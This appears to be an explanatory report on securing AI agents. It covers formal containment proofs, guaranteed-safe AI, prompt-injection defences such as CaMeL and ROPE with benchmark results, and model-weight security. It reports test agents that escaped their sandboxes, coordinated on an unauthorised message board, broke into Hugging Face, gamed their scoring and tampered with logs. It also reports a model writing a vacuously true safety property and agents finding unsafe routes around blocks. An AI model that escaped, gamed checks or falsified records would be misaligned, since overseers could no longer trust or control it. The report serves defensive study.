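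These assumptions imply that every step of the program satisfies its policy, whatever the AI does. For any run of the program, the second assumption lets us build a run of the abstract model with exactly the same actions, one step at a time. Every step of that run satisfies the policy by the first assumption, so the program's steps do too.

Applying this to a system in use requires one more assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. Everything the AI can do to the outside world must pass through the verified interface. If the pharmacy's chatbot could also reach the dispensing machine over the office network, the theorem would still be true, but it would not limit what the chatbot could dispense.

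The approach was tested on PocketFlow, a very small agent framework, with an interface of four actions. The policy let the agent read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny checked each part of the proof in one to three seconds, then translated the verified program into Python.

### What remains to be trusted

The AI model is not part of the trusted base, and neither are its training and its prompts. The trusted base does include the following:

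- the policy, and the definitions that match the program's states and events to those of the abstract model
- the assumption that no effect bypasses the interface
- the code that turns the model's raw output into one of the listed actions
- Dafny's verifier and compiler.

The proof also doesn't cover Python itself, the operating system or the hardware. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade and could give a program more privileges than it should have. They therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer. Proofs about operating systems and libraries could eventually cover some of these lower layers.

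According to Moon and Varshney, the guarantee does not weaken as AI becomes more capable. This is true of the theorem, which already allows for every possible action, but less clearly true of effect exclusivity. If a path around the interface exists, a more capable model is more likely to find it.

The guarantee is also weaker when the interface allows broad actions. If one of the listed actions is "run this command on the computer", the proof may show only that the agent runs commands. Coding agents usually need that action to be useful, so the method helps least with some of the most powerful agents in use. It works best where a few well-defined actions are enough and designers already follow the rule of least privilege, giving each component only the access it needs.

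Even with a narrow interface, the proof doesn't cover the meaning of what the model writes. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation. This is a serious omission for the pharmacy, because the chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose by answering a customer, which is a permitted action. It could also persuade the pharmacist to approve an order by describing it misleadingly, and the software would then dispense the order while complying fully with the policy.

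This study, in which Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, provided another example of a statement that is true for the wrong reason. Moon and Varshney normally hid the code from the step that wrote the safety property, so that the models wouldn't simply describe what the code already did, but they also ran the process with the code visible. One of the agents they tested had an important kind of effect that their template for safety properties didn't include. With access to the code, the model detected the mismatch and left the relevant field empty, so the property was true because it applied to nothing. It passed all three of the study's quality checks, and Dafny verified it.

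### Guaranteed safe AI

Containment verification covers only the software around the model. It can prove that a machine dispensed only approved orders, but not that the customers stayed healthy. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes verifying the AI's effects as well, using a mathematical world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The proof may also establish that the probability of a violation is below some limit.

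A small example is an AI that controls a drip, giving a patient one dose of a drug per hour. Let c be the concentration in the blood and d the amount that a dose adds. If a share k of the drug remains after an hour, the world model is

next c = k · c + d.

Suppose k is at most 0.8 and the specification is that c must never exceed 10. If the software limits every dose to 2, then whenever c is at most 10,

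next c ≤ 0.8 · 10 + 2 = 10.

A patient who starts below the limit therefore always stays below it, whichever doses up to 2 the AI chooses, so nobody needs to understand how it chooses them.

Now suppose the patient has weak kidneys, and 90% of the drug remains after an hour. With a dose of 2 every hour, the concentration passes 10 after the seventh dose and climbs towards 20. The proof contained no mistake, but the world model was wrong for this patient. One remedy is a more cautious world model that allows for any k up to 0.9. The largest dose that keeps the proof valid is then 1, since 0.9 · 10 + 1 = 10. But at that dose, the concentration in a patient with k = 0.8 would level off at no more than 5, which may be too little for the drug to work. Making a world model cover more possibilities may therefore limit what the AI can do.

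### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The best-known criticism of such plans is that proofs apply to symbols and not to physical things. Dickson (*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, 2024) expects at best guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. He also argues that proving a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money even without any worries about AI, so if such proofs were practical, we should already have some.

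His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

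Dickson also argues that the most worrying threats are too complicated to model. Predicting whether a new virus would harm people might require simulating a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes of the life of a single, unusually simple cell. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, makes the same argument and compares asking for such a model to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

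Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present. The proof about the drip assumed that the patient started with a concentration of at most 10, which would be false for someone who had already taken tablets at home. Dickson considers getting such data for models of people close to hopeless. Google's researchers needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the result filled 1.4 petabytes.

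One commenter objected that Dickson had made the proposals sound more ambitious than they were. The proposals' supporters had also suggested narrower guarantees, for example that a DNA synthesiser can't produce certain known pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a computer without the right credentials. The first requires a proof that the synthesiser's software rejects every order that matches an entry on a list, which can be done without simulating a body. That guarantee is useful, but it doesn't establish that the list contains everything dangerous, which is the biological question Dickson was asking.

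Defenders also answer that the past is a poor guide, because AI is making proofs much easier to produce and much more capable adversaries will make them more valuable. For software, events since 2024 have largely supported them. Verifying an important program once took years, but Claude wrote proofs for 239 programs in a few weeks. Dickson's main objections apply even if proofs are easy to produce, because a hospital would still need to know how quickly a particular patient's kidneys work. Dickson doubted that AI would help much with the models that guarantees depend on before it was too late. That seems less certain than it did in 2024, because AI now contributes to many sciences, but better science would still have to lead to a model reliable enough to base a guarantee on.

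*Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. It argues that developers who build only verified tools would lose out to competitors who build generally capable AI. This objection is weaker against verifying the software around a general model, as in containment verification, because developers can do that without giving up the model.

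The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds research in this area through its Safeguarded AI programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's funding as open and describes its researchers as experts in formal verification, in category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics) and in fitting AI into society. ARIA also funds Keystone, which Donaldson recently started with colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. They plan to use AI and proof assistants to build verified software, especially the systems that run large language models for users. Keystone needs an exact description of what those systems should do, but it doesn't need a model of human biology.

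## Which security design principles carry over to AI agents?

Principles that limit what an agent can do carry over fairly well because they don't depend on how the model works. They carry over much better than principles that rely on recognising bad input or fixing faults one at a time. However, agents under strict limits complete fewer tasks, sometimes only half as many.

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model can read its user's email, open files and send messages. Anyone who knows the user's email address can send the model text, which may include a prompt injection.

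### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege means giving each component only the access it needs, which requires listing those needs in advance. That is easy for a program that prints payslips. But an AI assistant's needs change with every request, so any fixed list will leave out access that some tasks need and grant more than most tasks need.

One solution is to reduce a model's privileges to those of whoever supplied the information it is processing. David C recommends this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A stranger can't open the user's files, so a model reading a stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either. It could summarise the email, but it couldn't look anything up to answer it.

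Another solution is to derive the permissions from the user's request, as a system called Progent does by generating a policy for tool calls from the task description. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested Progent with GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks. The agent completed 6.7% of the tasks with Progent and 46.7% with no defence. A request often doesn't reveal which tools the task will need, because that information is in emails and files the agent has yet to read.

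Isolation means keeping parts of a system separate so that a failure in one can't spread. It assumes that the designers know every channel between the parts and that little has to pass through them. A suspicious program can run in a sandbox with no outside access, but an AI assistant needs some outside access to be useful. Even strict designs leak a little information. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), most systems that control the flow of information allow a leak of at least one bit per run. That is too little to reveal the contents of a long report, but enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a company is about to be sold.

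### Instructions and data in one stream

Many older attacks get a computer to treat data as an instruction. The best known is SQL injection, named after the language in which programs send commands to databases. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types into an SQL command, the visitor can type something that changes the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. The cure is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it, such as

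find the customer whose name is ___

and sends the visitor's text separately. The database never reads that text as part of the command, whatever it contains. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites.

Language models don't separate instructions from data. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email become one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are also tokens. They can also train the model to ignore instructions between the markers, which makes the model less likely to follow them, but it still might.

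For this reason, David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Developers who expect an equally complete fix may build systems that can't tolerate a failure. The post instead describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged component that someone without its privileges tricks into misusing them. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C expects the risk in language models to remain. David C advises limiting the system's actions with ordinary code, and not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

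Users sometimes ask an agent to follow instructions found in outside data, which removes the separation between instructions and data. AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, includes a task in which the agent must read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them precisely. A forged instruction then differs from a genuine one only in who wrote it. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks by how much the user left open. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defence, attacks succeeded 79% of the time when outside text decided what the agent should do, and 32% of the time when the user's request fully specified the task. The first group had only 24 cases, but the same order appeared with most of the models they tested.

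### A plan that comes before the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, enforces the separation outside the model. It works rather like a parameterised query, since the commands come first and the data only fill the gaps. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three parts:

- A planning model sees the user's request but no outside text. It writes a plan in the form of a short program.
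- A quarantined model reads outside text and extracts information from it. It has no tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools. It labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.

Suppose the user writes, "Anna has emailed me to ask for a report. Please send it to her." The planning model might produce this plan:

1. *message* = the latest email from Anna
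2. *title* = the quarantined model's answer to "Which report does this message ask for?"
3. *file* = the file with that title in the user's folder
4. send *file* to Anna's address in the user's contacts

The planning model writes all four steps before anything opens the email, and it never sees what *message*, *title* or *file* contain. Before step 4, the interpreter checks a policy that the developers have written. A sensible one would be

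send file f to recipient r only if r may read f and r comes from a trusted source.

Suppose an attacker gets text into Anna's email. An instruction to forward the user's whole inbox would have no effect, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't send anything. The text might instead make the quarantined model answer "salaries" when Anna asked for "March sales". The interpreter would then fetch the wrong file but wouldn't send it, because the file's label doesn't list Anna as a reader. If Anna is allowed to read both files, she would receive the wrong one, because CaMeL limits where data can go but can't check whether the quarantined model's answer is correct.

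A plan may also contain choices, such as "if the email is urgent, send the file now, otherwise ask the user first". Text in the email can then influence which branch the interpreter takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can only choose between steps that the planning model has already written, so the harm depends on what those steps are.

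The same rules also block some legitimate requests. If Anna's email asks the user to send the report to her new colleague and gives an address, that address comes from an untrusted source, so the interpreter has to refuse or ask the user.

### What the separation costs

Ma, Li and colleagues measured this drawback on 57 AgentDojo tasks in banking, office chat and travel. They also attacked each model with injections that another language model had improved over six rounds.

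| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

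On average, the models completed 73% of the tasks without CaMeL and 37% with it. For GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL stopped attacks that succeeded about half the time without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered task completion by 30 percentage points and stopped attacks that rarely worked even without it. The case for using CaMeL with such a model depends on attackers being more skilled or persistent than those in the test.

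*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on the full benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, which lets the agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last, completed 59 of them, though a small share of attacks succeeded against it.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran it on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks with five models. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A better planner can foresee more of what the data might look like. The tests ran with CaMeL's policies on where data may go switched off, so a complete installation would probably reduce task completion further.

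The design is least suited to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The plan has to anticipate every window that might appear, and Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo. On 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete without the separation, the agent with the separation completed 28% in a single attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. Labels also help less here. A policy can refer to an action with a clear meaning, such as "send this file to Anna", but "click at this point on the screen" might log the user in or delete a folder.

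### Successors that follow the data

ROPE, the design by Ma, Xiao and colleagues, drops the fixed plan. A language model that sees only trusted information, mainly the user's request, decides where each sensitive value may come from. The agent then works freely, but before any action that changes something, ordinary code checks that every sensitive value appears in a permitted source. These sources are the user's request, messages from an authenticated sender whom the request names, and records that only the user or the platform can write.

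This solves the problem with Anna's colleague. If the user writes "send the report to the address Anna gives", ROPE can accept an address from an email that really came from Anna's account and refuse one from anybody else. But it would still accept a bad address if someone had broken into her account.

On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defense, and 0.3% of attacks succeeded against ROPE. *AutoDojo*, from the same research group, reports 43.3% of tasks completed and 2.9% of attacks successful with ROPE. On AgentDojo's office chat tasks, 15.2% of the standard attacks succeeded against ROPE with GPT-4o-mini. Ma, Xiao and colleagues prove that a value found only in text an attacker can write will never reach a guarded setting. But a language model decides how strict the rules are for each task, and the proof doesn't cover rules that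 are too loose.

Peters-Gill and colleagues studied groups of CaMeL agents working together. In their example, a coordinating agent gets information about job applicants from a database agent and asks a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. All three ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and an injection in the database still caused the messaging agent to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator had put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treats requests as trusted, so text that was data for one agent became an instruction for the next. They also proved that this weakness exists in every such hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source, provided the agents are flexible enough to pass results on.

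The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without a defence, so the benchmark can't show whether multi-CaMeL helps that model.

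### Three filters that each miss a tenth

Layered defence puts several protections in a row, so that an attack has to get past all of them. It depends on the layers failing for different reasons. Suppose the office assistant's developers install three filters, A, B and C, that scan incoming text for injections, and each misses 10% of attacks. As with ARC's three rare conditions, multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the misses are independent. If they are, 0.1 · 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three filters. If the filters all miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, the same as with one filter.

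It doesn't take much for the true figure to move away from 0.1%. Suppose one attack in ten exploits a vague request, and each filter misses 55% of those attacks but only 5% of the rest. Each filter still misses 10% overall (0.1 · 0.55 + 0.9 · 0.05). Even if the misses are independent within each group, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 · 0.55³ + 0.9 · 0.05³ ≈ 1.7%,

which is 17 times as high as the simple calculation suggests. An attacker who knows this will attack only vague requests and get past all three filters about 17% of the time.

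Real filters seem to share this weakness. Ma, Li and colleagues tested three of them, PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter, with GPT-4o-mini. When outside text determined what the agent should do, attacks succeeded between 46% and 54% of the time against each filter. When the user's request alone determined it, the rates were 17%, 4% and 21%. They tested each filter separately and tailored the attacks to it, so the results don't show how often one attack would beat all three. But the filters are weak on the same tasks, so it is a poor assumption that they fail independently.

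Foerster and colleagues added two checks to their screen-reading agent. One compared the model's report with the web page's code, and the other used a different model to confirm the report. Attacks succeeded against both, even when the researchers made the second check so sensitive that it raised many false alarms. Both checks relied on material that the attacker could influence.

A filter works well with a limit on access because the two fail for different reasons. The filter fails when an attack looks harmless, while the limit fails when someone has granted too much access. An attacker who rewords an email to get past the filter still hasn't changed the AI assistant's permissions.

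### Patching

Patching assumes that a fault has a definite location and stays fixed once repaired. If a program crashes on a certain file, its developers can correct the faulty line, and that file won't crash it again. A language model has no such line. Developers can block a known injection or train the model to ignore it, but an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases for this reason.

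PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on all five models. But after another model rewrote the attacks over six rounds, learning only whether each attempt had worked, 28% succeeded against GPT-4o-mini with PIGuard in place. The developers could train PIGuard on the new attacks, but as Ma, Li and colleagues point out, the attacker could then repeat the process against the improved version. KataGo's developer had the same experience when patching the Go program against new ways of playing.

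Patches still work on the ordinary software around a model. One such patch, Multi-CaMeL, prevents a whole class of failures because its interpreter rejects every instruction that depends on outside data, however an attacker words it.

### Open scrutiny of designs

Cryptographers publish their designs and keep only the keys secret, because they assume that attackers will eventually learn how a system works and that outside experts will find flaws the designers missed. This principle carries over well to the software around a model. CaMeL's code is public, which helped Peters-Gill and colleagues find and repair a flaw in how its agents communicate. Ma, Xiao and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every detail of ROPE.

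Filters and warnings in the prompt work poorly when attackers know how they work. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites a study in which attacks adapted to each target got past twelve recent defences. According to Ma, Li and colleagues, most of the filters and prompts in that study failed more than 90% of the time against attackers with full knowledge of the defence and ample resources. A company that deploys such a defence is therefore relying partly on secrecy.

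The principle of open design is harder to apply to the model itself. Publishing the weights lets anyone copy the model, and reviewers still couldn't read them as they would read a program. They can test the model's behaviour, but testing has limits.

### If the agent's own aims are wrong

All of these defences against prompt injection are designed for threats from outside the system. If the office assistant has a goal its developers don't want it to have, a filter for incoming text won't detect the problem, because the problem isn't in that text.

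In CaMeL, how much harm a model with the wrong aims can do depends on which model it is. A quarantined model that lies about Anna's email can do no more harm than one fooled by the email, since either has no tools and can only return false values. The planning model is a greater danger because it is a trusted part of the design. It could write a plan that sends the salaries file to a competitor. The labels would still restrict that plan, because the interpreter checks every call the same way, whatever the reason for it. ROPE's checks would similarly limit where a disloyal agent could send money. But neither design stops an agent from misleading its user in an ordinary reply.

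People or software can also inspect a written plan before the agent acts on it. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks rules that apply to the plan as a whole, such as "nobody disconnects a computer from the network without approval" or "every incident report that the agent opens, it later closes". In one test, which involved no prompt injection, a user in a hurry told the agent to skip the approval, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an unsafe plan. CaMeLoT blocked the unsafe plans in all four tests of this kind, and a simplified version of CaMeL blocked none. Nikolaou and colleagues had chosen rules that CaMeL can't express, so the comparison shows which additional rules CaMeLoT can enforce, but not how often it would catch a bad plan in practice. The check would work equally well if the plan was unsafe because of the model's own aims rather than the user's request, as long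 as the plan broke one of the rules.

Wrong aims also weaken layered defence. If a company uses three copies of one model to monitor each other, and training has given that model a wrong aim, all three copies will share it. Their misses would then coincide, and the 10% in the calculation above would be the better estimate. Similarly, using training to patch a bad behaviour may only teach the model when to hide it. Publishing a monitoring system's design may also help the agent, since models learn from public text.

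Of these principles, least privilege and isolation depend least on what the agent wants. An assistant without access to the salaries file can't leak it, whether it is loyal or not. How well such limits work depends on how many of the ways to cause harm they cover. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which a safety system blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and its agents were probably just trying to finish the job, with no sign of bad aims. An agent that did want to cause harm would have at least as much reason to look for another route, so a short list of permitted actions is safer than a long list of forbidden ones.

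## Can conventional information security withstand more capable AI?

Conventional information security, applied thoroughly, can still prevent most of the AI-assisted attacks that organisations face today. But protections that work only because attackers run out of time, money or patience get weaker as AI improves. Protections that rest on a proof or a physical limit should last longer. Encryption is harder to judge, because most of it depends on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard.

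Abbey Chaver, of the funder Coefficient Giving, divides information security for advanced AI into three jobs: protecting models and computing power from people, protecting computer systems from the AI itself, and coping with attackers who use AI. Most of the money and attention goes to the third. Chaver estimates that only about 120 people, equivalent to 40 to 60 working full time, have done significant work on the most neglected problems in the first two.

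### Keeping people away from the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or access limits, because all of those stay behind on the developer's computers. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to withstand:

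| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The report distinguishes 38 methods of attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored it. Many of them involve no hacking. The list that Nevo reproduces in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes bribery, extortion, planting someone in a job at the company, and an armed break-in.

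The leading laboratories' security levels in 2026 aren't publicly known. Chaver writes that the RAND report became a voluntary industry standard and appears in the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but a company can adopt the scale without publishing which level it has reached. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, notes that developers don't publicly state their levels and that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The first revision of a detailed standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, was published only in 2026. It assumes attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art", so it would be surprising if any developer already met it.

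What each level requires also changes as AI improves, because the levels depend on what each kind of attacker can do. Suppose a theft would take ten specialists three months. A small gang can't afford that, but it might if AI agents did the work of nine of them. A company could then drop from SL3 to SL2 without changing its security.

Some protections don't depend on the attacker's skill. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If the hardware lets only one megabyte per second leave the data centre, copying the whole model takes at least 11 days. Someone could bypass this limit by carrying a drive out of the building, but guards can watch for that.

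No such limit protects the knowledge of how to build a model. In July 2026, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extended the framework to methods and design know-how, and identified 44 ways of stealing them. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A competitor with enough computing power could then train a similar model without access to the original weights.

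### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Over several days, agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

About 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes meant to keep them apart. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. According to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark. They then spent days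 trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and some tried to tamper with logs.

OpenAI first reported that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to the news site The Decoder, but METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scoring worked. This looks like a much larger-scale version of the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured. A reason to think that breaking into Hugging Face would help their scores was enough for the agents to attack it.

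According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Developers who monitor agents by reading transcripts therefore need to store the originals where the agents can't change them, which is also an old rule for auditing human employees.

Isolation works in principle however capable the software is, because a computer with no internet connection can't break into Hugging Face. But a test of hacking skills needs tools, targets and a way to record scores, and every shared service is a possible channel. The OpenAI agents had separate sandboxes but could still communicate and reach the outside world. Moon and Varshney's containment proof would not have applied to such a system, because it assumes that every effect passes through the verified interface.

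Running many agents makes a small gap more dangerous. If each agent had a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of 1,200 would find it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%.

With true isolation, about one agent would escape on average. With a message board, that agent can tell the other 1,199.

Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. These cases are evidence of poor isolation rather than of AI that can defeat good isolation. They are still worrying, because these companies know more than almost anyone about what their models can do.

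California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported that month. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the law would apply to a finished product but not to the experiments that test its most dangerous abilities. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

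Chaver lists a more basic objection, that a superintelligent AI would evade any security people could build, so only alignment matters. Yudkowsky holds a similar view. But even if this is right, developers will use many systems that are dangerous without being superintelligent, and Chaver considers security most important if such systems arrive before anyone has solved alignment. Security work also depends less than interpretability does on how a particular AI is built.

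### Familiar weaknesses and faster attackers

On 24 November 2026, the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). According to the NCSC, the agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the NCSC said good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

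Attackers can do more damage without new techniques by checking more targets. Suppose one organisation in 100 has left a password exposed online. A criminal who can check 100 organisations a month will find about one victim, while AI agents that check 10,000 will find about 100. Until now, most organisations with exposed passwords have escaped attack only because nobody checked them.

Much of the concern is about ARTEX, an open-source tool for testing an organisation's defences. Attackers were abusing it within weeks of its release in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October, but it continued to spread. A search of internet data found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belong to researchers and security teams, so the number of attackers is unknown.

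The FBI warned on 5 December that attackers had been using AI against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. It named no victims and gave no count. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

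Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to *Double Trouble*, a November 2026 article on the Japanese news site Nippon.com. The daily rate had risen about eightfold. Many of these breaches probably involved AI, but the total doesn't show how many, and the trend may have been different in other countries. In early November, UK officials said that experts had not yet observed a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws.

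The Japanese figures are compatible with the NCSC's reassurance, because organisations don't always prevent the breaches they could. But the reassurance covers only attacks the NCSC knows about. Today's AI tools are easy to detect, and the agency warned that future ones might not be. Its assessment would miss any stealthier tools already in use.

### A hardened network

A week after that assessment, the UK's AI Security Institute published a result that makes good practice look less likely to be enough. In April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Both models named in the title got in on every completed run without human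 help, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never got in.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its success rate on this network is probably at least 78%, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

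Thesis9 also explains why the result doesn't mean anyone can break into a real company for $50. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. A human defender might have noticed the intrusion during those five hours. But safeguards only protect against people who use the model through its developer, so the result is another reason to worry about the weights being stolen.

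The NCSC responded on 1 December by saying that risk analyses from 2025 or earlier are probably out of date, fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports. Its advice was familiar, but the deadlines were shorter. It wants organisations to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

The FBI's recommendations also reflect the speed of these attacks. It wants organisations to contain intrusions automatically but require a person's approval for payments, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. This division is sensible because someone whose laptop is cut off by mistake loses an hour's work, whereas money that an attacker has moved abroad may never be recovered.

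### Who gains in the long run?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders can't use it as freely. An attacker can usually try again if an agent makes a mistake, but a defensive agent's mistake might shut down the computers in a hospital's intensive care unit. Chismon thinks autonomous defence isn't yet mature enough to rely on.

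Defenders also have to install the updates that fix flaws. Suppose a typical company takes 30 days to install an update, and attackers need 20 days after its release to exploit the flaw it fixes. The company is then exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29. Finding and fixing more flaws could therefore make slow companies less safe for a while, because attackers can use each published update to locate the flaw it fixes.

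The main argument for defenders is that flaws can run out. If developers add a new flaws each year and fix a share f of the existing ones, the number of flaws N settles where additions equal repairs:

a = f · N, so N = a / f.

If a large collection of software gained 1,000 new flaws a year and developers repaired 10% of the existing flaws each year, the total would level off at 10,000. If AI raised the share repaired to 50%, the total would fall to 2,000. But AI also writes a growing share of new code, and if that raised the number of new flaws fivefold, the total would return to 10,000.

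Repairs have accelerated. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in a single month. AISI spent two weeks searching a test version of its own cloud platform with a range of leading models, and found and fixed several real problems. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare, expects AI eventually to find all the flaws that have gone unnoticed in software for years. But he told Nolan (2026), in *'This isn't over'*, to expect "two years of pretty scary disclosures" first.

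The evidence on how well models find flaws is mixed. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the consulting firm Booz Allen in which models scored close to the maximum on a flaw the testers had planted, but all nine leading models scored zero on a real, previously unseen flaw in a large software library. That is only one flaw, and Claude, while proving properties of 123 libraries, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Even a search that finds hundreds of bugs, however, may miss one that an attacker finds.

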